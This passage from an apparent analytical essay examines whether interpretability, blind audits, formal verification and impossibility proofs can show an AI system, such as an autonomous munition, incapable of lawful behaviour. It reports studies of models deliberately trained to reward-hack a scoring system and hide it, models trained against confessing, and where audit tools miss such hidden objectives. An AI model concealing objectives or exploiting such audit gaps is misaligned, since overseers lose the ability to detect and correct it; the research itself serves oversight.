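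For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add a correction that makes the substitute model's output match the original's exactly, and then measure how much of the graph depends on the correction. The features accounted for 0.61 of the graph on a strict score, which counts only influence that passes through features all the way, and 0.80 on a more lenient one. They call the unexplained part "dark matter". In one case, a user asked for malware using scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was unexplained error, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

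The graphs also left out what determines which earlier words a model attends to. When the model correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it had picked the option marked as correct, but not how it had identified 1945 as the year. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues have since added attention to the graphs (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025).

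By default, a graph also omits features that are inactive on the prompt being studied, and this omission matters more for claims of absence. Sometimes a feature is inactive because another has suppressed it, and that suppression is the important fact. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that stay inactive when the model recognises a famous name. If a munition had a "hold fire" feature that something else suppressed, the graph for an unlawful strike might not show it, and an inspector could wrongly conclude that the feature did not exist.

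Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record even at finding a model's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested them on artificial data whose true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. On real models, autoencoders with some components left random scored about as well as fully trained ones, both on how interpretable their features looked (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

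In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published results that led them to shift effort away from SAEs. They tried to detect harmful user requests, including ones disguised with tricks absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new tricks. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new tricks. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

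They also ran a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, and it did significantly worse than a probe on the activations themselves, apparently because the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. An inspector who searched only the SAE's dictionary might have concluded that the model had no clear representation of harmful intent, although a simple linear probe could find one in the same activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that SAEs did not consistently beat simple baselines.

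NLAs are easier to read but not obviously more reliable. Those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recover 60–80% of the variation in activations, yet some of their claims are plainly false, such as that a text names a particular king when it only mentions the dynasty. In *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers started an NLA off with deliberately false descriptions. After training, it rebuilt 68% of the variation, against 70% for a normal NLA, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. The model was small, but the result shows that an accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true description.

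### Blind audits

An inspection is hard to score when nobody knows the right answer, so in a blind audit one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the scoring system used during its training and to hide that it was doing so. For instance, it would put chocolate in recipes because it had been given text stating that the scoring system favoured chocolate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective.

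Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same task to AI agents. Earlier successes had depended on access to the model's training data, but agents with an NLA could succeed without it. SAEs did not reliably help. The scoring system's flaws appeared in the output of an NLA that read activations just before the middle of the model, but not in the output of one that read them two-thirds of the way through. An auditor who used only the later layer would have missed the motive.

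*AuditBench* is a much larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, and did not look inside the target.

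Whether tools that read or change a model's internals helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target model. On one of the easier kinds of target, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered success by three to four percentage points, partly because misleading output led the agent to pursue false leads. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is weak by late-2026 standards, so a stronger model might use the tools better.

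These rates can go into the formula for a failed elicitation attempt. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model lacks some behaviour, and an audit that would find the behaviour 58% of the time if it were present fails to find it. The probability of absence rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.42), or about 70%. On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, average success across tools was 22.2%. At that rate, a failed audit would raise the probability from 50% to 56%.

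Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes audits never raise false alarms. *AuditBench* can't test that assumption, since every model in it had a planted behaviour and the agent always submitted guesses. A regulator who wants to establish that a behaviour is absent also needs to know what auditors report about models without one.

Taylor and colleagues included three models with nothing hidden, and the testers wrongly suspected all three in the first stage. Probes for deception correctly gave high readings on Cedar, but the testers did not trust them enough to act on them. The opposing team had given some models harmless habits, such as double negatives, which set off the probes. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) reports a similar problem. A language model that could query 32 medical prediction models, but not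 inspect their internals, found planted flaws in 96% of runs, but many of the other problems it reported failed a check.

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to read. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) studied odd behaviours that models had picked up naturally. One model misreported the range of a short function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They asked an AI agent to predict whether such edits would change a behaviour, with and without tools that read the model's activations. SAEs, NLAs and a third kind of tool that answers questions about activations did not improve its predictions, although they had helped in audits of planted behaviours.

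### What partial explanations can add

Optimists reply that an incomplete explanation can still be useful. Despite their results, Smith and colleagues argue that a decent approximation might be enough to detect deception or debug a strange failure. They used SAEs to find formatting differences in their own dataset that would have let a probe score well without detecting what it was meant to detect.

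Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The idea that the user's first language was really Russian recurred in the NLA's descriptions. The researchers used this as a lead and searched the training data, where they confirmed it by finding prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language.

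The reply is convincing for claims that something is present, because one confirmed lead is enough, however much else the tool missed. Partial explanations can also support a claim that something is absent, but only alongside evidence that would fail for different reasons. Suppose a developer filtered all pictures of ambulances out of the training data, training on some ambulances did not help the model recognise other kinds, and a probe for ambulances scored no better than chance. Any one of these findings could mislead, but all three are less likely to mislead in the same direction.

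### What a claim of absence would have to include

*Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) examines whether a compressed language model had lost specialist knowledge or merely failed to output it. The model, called Cloe, had been compressed so that each weight could take only three values, and it did badly on specialist exam questions. A probe on the original model's final layer picked the right answer out of four 43.76% of the time, nearly as often as the original model itself. On Cloe, the probe was right 26.19% of the time, where chance is 25%. The paper concludes, fairly carefully, that the information is substantially absent from Cloe's representation.

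Before relying on a claim like this, a regulator would need to know which layers, inputs and configurations the inspection covered, and how much of the model's computation the method explains. The final layer is a sensible place to look because all of the model's output passes through it. But written reasoning before an answer changes the activations there, so a finding about direct answers does not necessarily apply when the model reasons first. Similarly, a finding about a munition's daytime images does not necessarily apply to images taken at dusk.

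The claim would also need an error rate on known cases, with misses and false alarms counted separately. The researchers checked their probe on artificial activations, where it scored 100% when the answer was present and about chance when it was absent. This check was easy because the artificial answers had exactly the linear form that the probe detects. The original model was a better test, but it was only one case. The *AuditBench* results suggest that an error rate measured on one kind of model may not apply to another. Even a familiar method can miss something obvious. In one test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, their NLA detected less awareness of being tested than the model stated openly, apparently because they sampled only 50 word fragments from each long response.

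Finally, the regulator would need a causal test. For the munition, engineers could take matched images of a civilian and a combatant and swap the model's activations between them, one layer at a time. If any swap changes the decision to fire, the model uses some difference between the two images, regardless of the probe results. The engineers would then need to check whether that difference was the person's status or only the background. If no swap changes the decision on a large and varied set of pairs, the munition probably does not use the distinction in those conditions. The model could still contain the information without using it, and retraining might then connect that information to the decision.

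A well-supported finding of this kind would be strong evidence against using the munition in a town. It would not show that the munition is inherently incapable of compliant behaviour, because it could still comply when used against tanks in the desert.

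## What formal verification can and cannot prove

Testing a system on some inputs cannot guarantee how it will behave on others. Formal verification can prove mathematically that a system has a precisely stated property for every input in a stated range. The property can be that a certain output never occurs, so a proof can show that a trained network is unable to do something. But proofs are hard to produce for the very large networks people most want to check, and legal requirements are hard to state as provable properties.

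### A proof about a small network

Many neural networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider a network with two of them and one input, x, which lies between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

Suppose a munition feeds a sensor reading into this network as x, and calls off its attack only if y reaches 0.8. Testers could try a million readings without seeing it call off an attack, but they would not have tried the values between those readings.

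The simplest way to cover all of them is to work out the range of each quantity. h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so the largest y these ranges allow is 1 − 2·0 = 1. This interval bound is above 0.8, so it doesn't show whether y can exceed 0.8. It is too loose because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, and no single x gives both.

h₂ switches on at x = 0.5. Below that point h₂ is zero, so y = x, which is at most 0.5. Above it, y = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x, which is also at most 0.5. So y never reaches 0.8, and this munition can never call off an attack.

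The proof covers untested places and weather, because they can affect the network only through x, but it does not cover changes to the rest of the system. If engineers lower the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.4, the munition will call off its attack at x = 0.5. A regulator with a perfect proof about the network therefore still needs to know which configurations the rules permit.

### Branch and bound

Verification software automates this kind of argument with a method called branch and bound. The program computes a quick bound, and if that doesn't settle the question, it splits the problem and bounds each part separately. It discards every part whose bound is below 0.8 and keeps splitting the others, until none are left or it finds an input that really does reach 0.8. With nothing more than interval bounds, it can deal with the small network in three parts:

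| Range of x | Largest h₁ | Smallest h₂ | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits needed. For every number z, ReLU(z) is at least z/2. Putting this into the formula for y gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 for the whole range without splitting. The program α,β-CROWN automatically adjusts the slopes of lines like z/2 and splits only when necessary. It won the latest annual contest for these tools, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

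Splitting can produce too many cases to check because each ReLU is either on or off, so n units have 2^n combinations of states. Fixing the state of every unit reduces the network to a linear formula. The small network has four combinations, but only two occur because h₁ is never off for a positive x. A network with 300 units has about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified properties of 45 prototype networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. Their program delays deciding whether each unit is on or off, and for many units it never has to decide. It proved, for example, that the advice "clear of conflict" never appears when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. This shows that a network cannot give one kind of wrong advice. To show that a network is incapable of compliance, a regulator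 would need to prove that it can never give the right advice.

### What two theorems rule out

Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "never outputs 7". Unless all programs have the property or none do, no single procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether that program has it. People sometimes cite the theorem as a reason why nobody can verify an AI system, but it does not rule out proofs about a particular program, as the small network shows.

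The theorem also depends on programs having unlimited memory. Donaldson (2026) explains in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that most interesting verification problems are undecidable for software with unbounded state but decidable for finite systems. A network with fixed weights, a fixed input size and numbers of fixed precision is finite, so in principle a computer could try every input. In practice there are far too many. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. A language model that works in a loop and can write to unlimited files is closer to the programs Rice's theorem covers, though the theorem still allows proofs about particular models.

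The more serious limit is speed. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that checking whether a given input breaks the property is easy, since it takes one run of the network, but nobody knows a method that always finds such an input quickly if one exists.

One of the competition's benchmarks illustrates the difficulty by turning logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) is 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. The network has one such unit per clause, and their outputs add up to zero only if every clause is true. The network must also reject fractions, such as a = 0.5. The small network above can do this, because its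 output is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive everywhere in between. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which would prove that P = NP. Most computer scientists consider that very unlikely.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier to verify. But it affects the two sides of an incapacity dispute differently. The manufacturer can refute a claim of incapacity with one input on which the network does what it supposedly can't. The regulator has to show that no such input exists, and nobody knows how to write a short proof of that for networks in general.

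### The networks that verifiers can handle

In the competition's main track, thirteen tools faced 3,373 questions about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182, so it settled 94% of them. This does not mean that it would settle 94% of questions about any network, since participants voted on which benchmarks to include. The networks and questions included these:

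| Network | Parameters | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Does the advice follow given rules over ranges of five inputs? |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Does the label stay the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255? |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | Does the label stay the same if the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre? |
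| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Does the label stay the same if anything from one pixel to all of them changes slightly? |

Developers of the leading AI models generally do not publish their size. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying language models, used openly available ones with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The largest is about 500 times the size of VGGNet-16 and nearly a million times the size of the vision transformers, which are a better comparison because language models are usually transformers too. The vision transformers in the benchmark were deliberately given fewer layers because transformers are so hard to verify.

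Most questions about images in the competition are also narrow. A proof that a photograph of an ambulance keeps its label under slight noise doesn't apply to any other photograph. Attempts at even these proofs often fail. The proposer of one benchmark prepared it by running α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers that had been trained to resist small changes. The tool had up to 1,000 seconds for each question and left 2,994 unresolved. One of the classifiers labelled 85% of its test images correctly, but the tool could guarantee the correct label under small changes for only 60%.

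*BEAVER* notes that sound verification of large language models is generally considered infeasible because of their scale, and aims for a weaker result. For a given prompt, it determines whether each response with a probability above a chosen tolerance is acceptable. At a tolerance of one in a thousand, fewer than 1,000 responses can qualify. But any particular long answer usually has a much lower probability, so most of what a model might write could remain unchecked. A different prompt would also need a new analysis.

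*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether the next word predicted by GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, would stay the same under slight changes to the numbers that represent the prompt. For one size of change, the method gave a guarantee in 20 of 50 samples. The guarantee includes a safety margin that produced no false guarantees in 450 cases, whereas a smaller margin had produced some. Because the margin is based on testing, the guarantee is not strictly a proof.

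Verification tools also have bugs. The competition recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT, an established tool, as wrong or without a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an output very close to a cutoff can fall on the other side when the network runs. For now, a regulator who relies on a tool's claim to have proved a property has to trust the tool, though the organisers hope eventually to require tools to back such claims with a proof that other software can check.

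### Using explanations to shorten proofs

A proof can be much shorter if it takes advantage of how a network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 tiny transformers, each trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Inspecting the models showed that they give each number a weight, which grows about 3.4 times for each increase of one, and then copy the number with the most weight. The researchers used different amounts of this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy:

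| Proof | Computing operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every possible list | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check the model's main parts separately | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. It only has to check lists with at most three different numbers, because the order of the numbers hardly affects the model's output. The third proof takes sixteen times less computation than the second but loses a lot of accuracy.

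Gross and colleagues prove that their calculation gives a valid lower bound for any model of this type, so an incorrect explanation makes the bound weaker but not false. This is an advantage over a probe, whose results can be misleading.

The result also suits the incapacity claim, which is about a rate, because Gross and colleagues bound an average score. The score can be anything with a formal definition. If it counts unlawful actions, a proof that the average is at least 5% shows that p(c) is at most 95%, so the configuration misses a compliance threshold of 99%. The proof would need a mathematical description of the situations the system meets, which is easy to write for random lists of numbers but not for a battlefield.

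A proof of incapacity would also have to allow for whatever the explanation leaves out. The unexplained parts of the model, which count as working as badly as possible in a proof of good performance, must here count as working as well as possible, so a large unexplained remainder could always contain the missing ability. Gross and colleagues found that these allowances accumulate as a proof moves through a model's components. If each layer can double the error it receives and adds one unit of its own, the proof must allow for 1,023 units after ten layers, even if the real errors mostly cancel out.

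Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to generate them, in principle, from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one dictionary of features for many layers. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the resulting bounds were informative for some individual layers but vacuous for the whole model, like a guarantee that accuracy is at least 0%. The paper also reports that Wu and colleagues used a more detailed explanation to get a tighter bound without lengthening the proof, in small models that had learned operations from group theory. The approach seems sound, but it is far from working on the kind of model that would be used in a weapon.

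### The law as a formula

A verifier needs a precise property to check, however much computing power it has. "y reaches 0.8" is precise because it is a condition on numbers. Nobody has a similar condition for "the image shows a civilian", because nobody has a formula that picks out all the arrays of pixels that show civilians. Labelled photographs provide examples but don't define the category. If engineers had a reliable formula, they could use it as the targeting software instead of training a network.

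Often the image does not even contain the answer. A man digging beside a road may be clearing a drain or burying a mine, and the pixels could be the same in both cases. Proportionality is no easier to express, because there is no agreed unit for civilian harm or for military advantage.

Researchers therefore prove results about substitutes. One of the competition's benchmarks defines "an image of a vehicle at this distance" as any image a second network generates when given that distance. A proof about those images applies to real photographs only to the extent that the generated images resemble them.

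Another benchmark is based on the European Union's requirement that chatbots disclose that they are not human. It uses questions from an existing dataset in which users ask whether they are talking to a human, along with rewordings that keep the same meaning. Each version was converted into a list of 30 numbers, and the smallest possible box was drawn around the versions of each question. The tools were then used to try to prove that a small network recognises every point in each box as such a question. But a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the boxes, and some points inside them may correspond to a different question or to no sentence at all.

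A regulator could prove incapacity without a complete definition of lawful conduct by finding one requirement that applies in every permitted use and proving that the system never meets it. Such a requirement is hard to find. Even the ability to call off an attack may not qualify, because a munition without it might have a lawful use against tanks in an empty desert.

### The guaranteed safe AI programme

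*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes to extend formal guarantees from software to its effects on the world. The proposal has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the munition, the world model would have to include people, vehicles, terrain and weather, and the specification would have to express distinction and proportionality.

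*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written later by one of the paper's co-authors, calls an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds the most substantive critiques. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Engineers can prove that a spacecraft's software is free of certain bugs, but they can't prove that the spacecraft will land. Dickson also accuses the programme's supporters of promising 0% failure rates for complex physical systems. Martinez Suñe replies that this is inaccurate, because the specification can include probabilities.

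The reply is correct about the paper, and it matters for weapons because the compliance threshold also tolerates some failures. But it doesn't answer the objection about the world. A proof that a munition harms civilians in fewer than 1% of desert encounters depends on an assumption about how often civilians cross that desert. That figure has to come from observation, which has all the uncertainties of testing.

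In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that a world model that could guarantee the safety of biological designs would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A commenter on the reply to critics asked how anyone would write a specification that forbids an AI from exploiting human psychology. Both examples are more extreme than a targeting system, but "excessive" harm is not obviously easier to specify than exploitation.

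Supporters of formal verification argue that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. This is a good answer for a developer who chooses the design, but less useful to a regulator who has to judge the weapon an army has built. A developer's failure to prove a weapon safe also would not show that the weapon is incapable of lawful use, since a proof might exist but be too hard to find.

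### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification was rare before AI could write proofs, because writing them took so much work. Donaldson gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. Adding one feature took around a person-year of extra proof work. Donaldson had largely switched from formal methods to random testing because formal methods did not scale, but found that the leading AI models of late 2025 were markedly better at writing proofs. With their help, Donaldson quickly completed a sizeable proof in the proof assistant Lean, without having used it before. Users do not have to trust the AI, because a separate program checks each step and rejects mistakes.

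AI has also made verification tools easier to build. Two researchers had Anthropic's Claude Code write Stony Brook University's vibecheck over two months, and the tool came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 questions in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

But making proofs easier to produce does not remove the computational limits. Donaldson doubts that AI changes them fundamentally, since even a clever language model cannot reduce the number of states a system has. AI might help by finding unnoticed regularities in a network that would allow a short proof, like the ones Gross and colleagues found in their tiny transformers. Nobody knows how much of this regularity a large model contains.

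In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark suggests having AI write ordinary programs and prove them correct, instead of deploying a powerful network directly. He reported success rates between 27% and 82%, depending on the programming language, and expected them to rise soon. Higher rates would make it easier to replace a learned system with one that people can verify, but they would not prove anything about the learned system.

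AI has helped much less with the specification problem. As Donaldson points out, a proof checker cannot detect that a theorem misstates the intended property, so people have to review specifications more carefully now that proofs are easy to produce. AI can draft a definition of "civilian" and search for cases where it gives absurd results, but states would still have to agree that the definition captures the law.

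Donaldson's new project, Keystone, avoids this difficulty by verifying a property that is easy to state. The specification is the exact mathematical function that a language model's weights define, and the project aims to prove that the software running the model computes this function correctly. Such a proof would be valid whether or not the model obeys the law.

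## Proofs that no system of a given kind could comply

Testing, inspection and verification all start from a particular system. Some proofs start instead from something that every system of a kind shares, such as its sensor, task or architecture, and derive a limit that no amount of training can remove. Such a proof could save a regulator from having to search through configurations, but the limit may not apply to a system that violates one of the proof's premises.

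### What a sensor cannot tell apart

Suppose a munition has only a heat sensor, which reports each vehicle as a small, medium or large patch. Let P be the distribution of readings from lawful targets, here tanks, and Q the distribution from unlawful ones, here buses:

| Reading | Tanks (P) | Buses (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 20% | 30% |
| Large | 70% | 10% |

The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of readings. In the table, the set containing only "large" gives the largest difference, 70% − 10%, so TV(P, Q) is 0.6.

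Any targeting software for this sensor, learned or hand-written, amounts to a choice of which readings to attack. By the definition of TV, the share of tanks it attacks can exceed the share of buses it attacks by at most 0.6. Software that sometimes decides at random can do no better, because it only mixes several such choices. The two kinds of error are attacking a bus and sparing a tank, so

(share of buses attacked) + (share of tanks spared) ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q).

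With a TV of 0.6, the two error rates add up to at least 40%, so one of them must be at least 20%. Attacking only the large patches reaches this minimum, with 10% of buses attacked and 30% of tanks spared. More training data or a bigger network cannot improve on it, because no processing after the sensor can distinguish two vehicles that produce the same reading. The white flag that a heat sensor cannot register is the extreme case. If surrendering and fighting soldiers produce the same readings, TV is zero and the error rates add up to at least 100%.

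The munition can still avoid hitting buses by not firing. If the rules let it attack at most 1% of buses, it can attack at most 1% + 60% = 61% of tanks. Complying therefore limits how useful it can be, as with the munition whose trigger is disconnected. If the job requires stopping 65% of tanks, no software for this sensor can do it within the rules, but if it requires stopping 50%, the bound doesn't settle whether any can.

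The limit can be far lower than 61%. With the sensor in the table, the best way to keep attacks on buses down to 1% is to attack one in ten large patches, which stops only 7% of tanks. A different sensor with the same total variation distance could reach 61% if 60% of tanks gave a reading that no bus gives. A regulator who knows both distributions can therefore prove a lower limit than one who knows only the distance between them.

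One way around this limit is to get more information from a second sensor, an operator or another look. On the better sensor, 40% of tanks are indistinguishable from some of the buses. Five independent looks would leave only about 1% of tanks in doubt (0.4^5), but repeated looks at a parked vehicle are seldom independent.

The other way to avoid the bound is to use the munition where there are fewer buses. The 1% limit above is a share of buses, whereas the compliance threshold applies to all encounters. Suppose that in some desert only one encounter in a hundred involves a bus. A munition that attacks every large patch there hits a bus in 0.1% of encounters, well within a 1% tolerance, and stops 70% of tanks. The bound proves incapacity only if every permitted configuration uses the same sensor and operates where encounters with civilians are frequent enough.

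For a camera, the distance (TV) is hard to establish. Any software that works gives a lower bound. If a network attacks 85% of tanks and 5% of buses, for example, TV is at least 0.8. The regulator needs an upper bound, and the failure of every network so far does not provide one, since a better network might separate the images. An upper bound has to come from the physics of the sensor or from cases in which the images are the same, like the man digging beside a road.

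### Requirements that conflict

A rule can also be impossible to follow because two of its requirements are incompatible. The best-known example involves COMPAS, a program that courts use to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups.

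Both could be right, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with a short identity. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, called the base rate. The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag, so it correctly flags p(1 − FNR) of the group. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. For each correct flag there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrong flags as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false-positive rate:

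FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups but p differs, FPR has to differ as well. With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, two groups of 1,000 people come out like this:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |

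An innocent person in the first group is three times as likely to be flagged as one in the second. The program could raise the second group's false-positive rate to 20% by wrongly flagging 150 people there instead of 50, but then only 57% of that group's flags would be correct, and its members could fairly complain about that too.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give a score instead of a flag. They considered three conditions:

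- In each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score, x, in both groups.
- People who do reoffend have the same average score, y, in both groups.

The first condition makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = (1 − p)x + py. Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal unless prediction is perfect, where x is 0 and y is 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the three conditions can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect, so allowing small deviations does not remove the conflict.

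A law that required all three would make every imperfect risk score unlawful wherever base rates differ. It would also rule out a judge's estimates of the same risks made without a computer. The proof of incapacity is valid, but the fault is in the rule, not the model, so any replacement for a banned program would have the same problem. Lawmakers can avoid this by choosing which kind of equality matters most for the decision, or by allowing a generous tolerance.

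A program can again escape the proof by doing nothing. If it flags nobody, its false-positive rate is 0% and its false-negative rate is 100% in both groups, which is equal but useless. A better response is to question the base rates. Records usually show who was rearrested, and if the police watch one group more closely, part of the difference between the groups may come from the policing.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

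A transformer, the usual kind of language model, has a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the words at once. One pass through the layers produces one new word or word fragment. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a limit on what a single pass can compute, whatever the weights are.

The proofs assume that the numbers inside the transformer have limited precision, which grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million words, each number has a small multiple of 20 bits. Any problem such a transformer can solve in one pass belongs to a class called logspace-uniform TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, using components that can output the majority value of their inputs. The circuits may get moderately wider as the input gets longer. "Logspace-uniform" means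 that a procedure using very little memory can construct the circuit for each input length.

Tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups seems to lie outside this class. Someone swaps two cups at a time, and the model must output the ball's position after n swaps. If TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, as complexity theorists widely believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this in one pass for every n.

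*Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that the limit also holds for arithmetic far more precise than anyone could use in practice.

Writing down intermediate steps does work. If the model records the ball's position after every swap, each new pass has to deal with only one swap, and a thousand swaps take about a thousand passes. The depth of the computation then grows with the length of the written reasoning, so the theorem about a single pass no longer limits it. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* cites a paper whose title gives the general result, "Chain of thought empowers transformers to solve inherently serial problems". The model can do the same job with less computation by writing a few lines of code that follow the ball and having an ordinary computer run them, much as GPT-6 Astra had a program find routes through its mazes.

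The limit could matter for a weapon because these extra steps take time. A munition that needs 50 milliseconds per pass and has two seconds to decide can take only 40 steps. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that circuits for problems in TC⁰ finish in constant time, given enough parallel processors. Transformers have this limit because they were built to run in parallel, which also makes it practical to train them on a huge scale. Any other architecture that people can scale up in the same way will probably have similar limits.

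Even so, the theorem is weak evidence that any real system is incapable of a given task. Like Rice's theorem, it covers inputs of unlimited length. A limited number of swaps can be combined in pairs, then the results combined in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps need only ten rounds, and a model with several dozen layers may have room for them in a single pass. The theorem also concerns getting every input right, while a compliance threshold tolerates some errors. Finally, a regulator would have to show that obeying the law involves a problem outside TC⁰. Following one armed man through a crowd might be such a problem, but nobody has shown that telling a tank from a bus is one.

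### Facts that a model has hardly seen

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible but false statements. Any model that gives every possible string of words some probability will do so occasionally. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) goes much further and proves a lower bound on how often this happens, even if the training text contains no errors.

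To illustrate the bound, suppose a fifth of the birthday statements in new text are about people whose birthdays the training text did not give. This fifth is the missing mass. We can estimate it from the training text alone, because it is roughly the share of birthday statements in that text that appear exactly once.

The bound applies to models that are calibrated in a particular sense. If all possible statements are grouped by the probability the model gives them, each group must make up the same share of the model's output as it does of new text. A model that only repeated birthdays from its training text would not be calibrated, since those would be 100% of its output but only 80% of new text. To be calibrated, it must also produce birthdays that were not in its training text, and these must make up about 20% of its output. It cannot determine which of 365 dates is right, so all but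 one in 365 of these statements will be false, and hallucinations will make up about 19.9% of its output.

In general, according to a restatement in *Innovation* (2026), the hallucination rate of a calibrated model is roughly the missing mass, with an error of order K/|U|. Here |U| is the number of possible statements absent from the training text, and K is an upper limit on the number of true statements. In the birthday example, K/|U| is about 1/365. This version assumes that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and equally likely to turn up. Without the second assumption, the error grows with the number of training statements, n, and the bound becomes vacuous once n exceeds |U|/K − 1, which is a few hundred statements in the birthday example.

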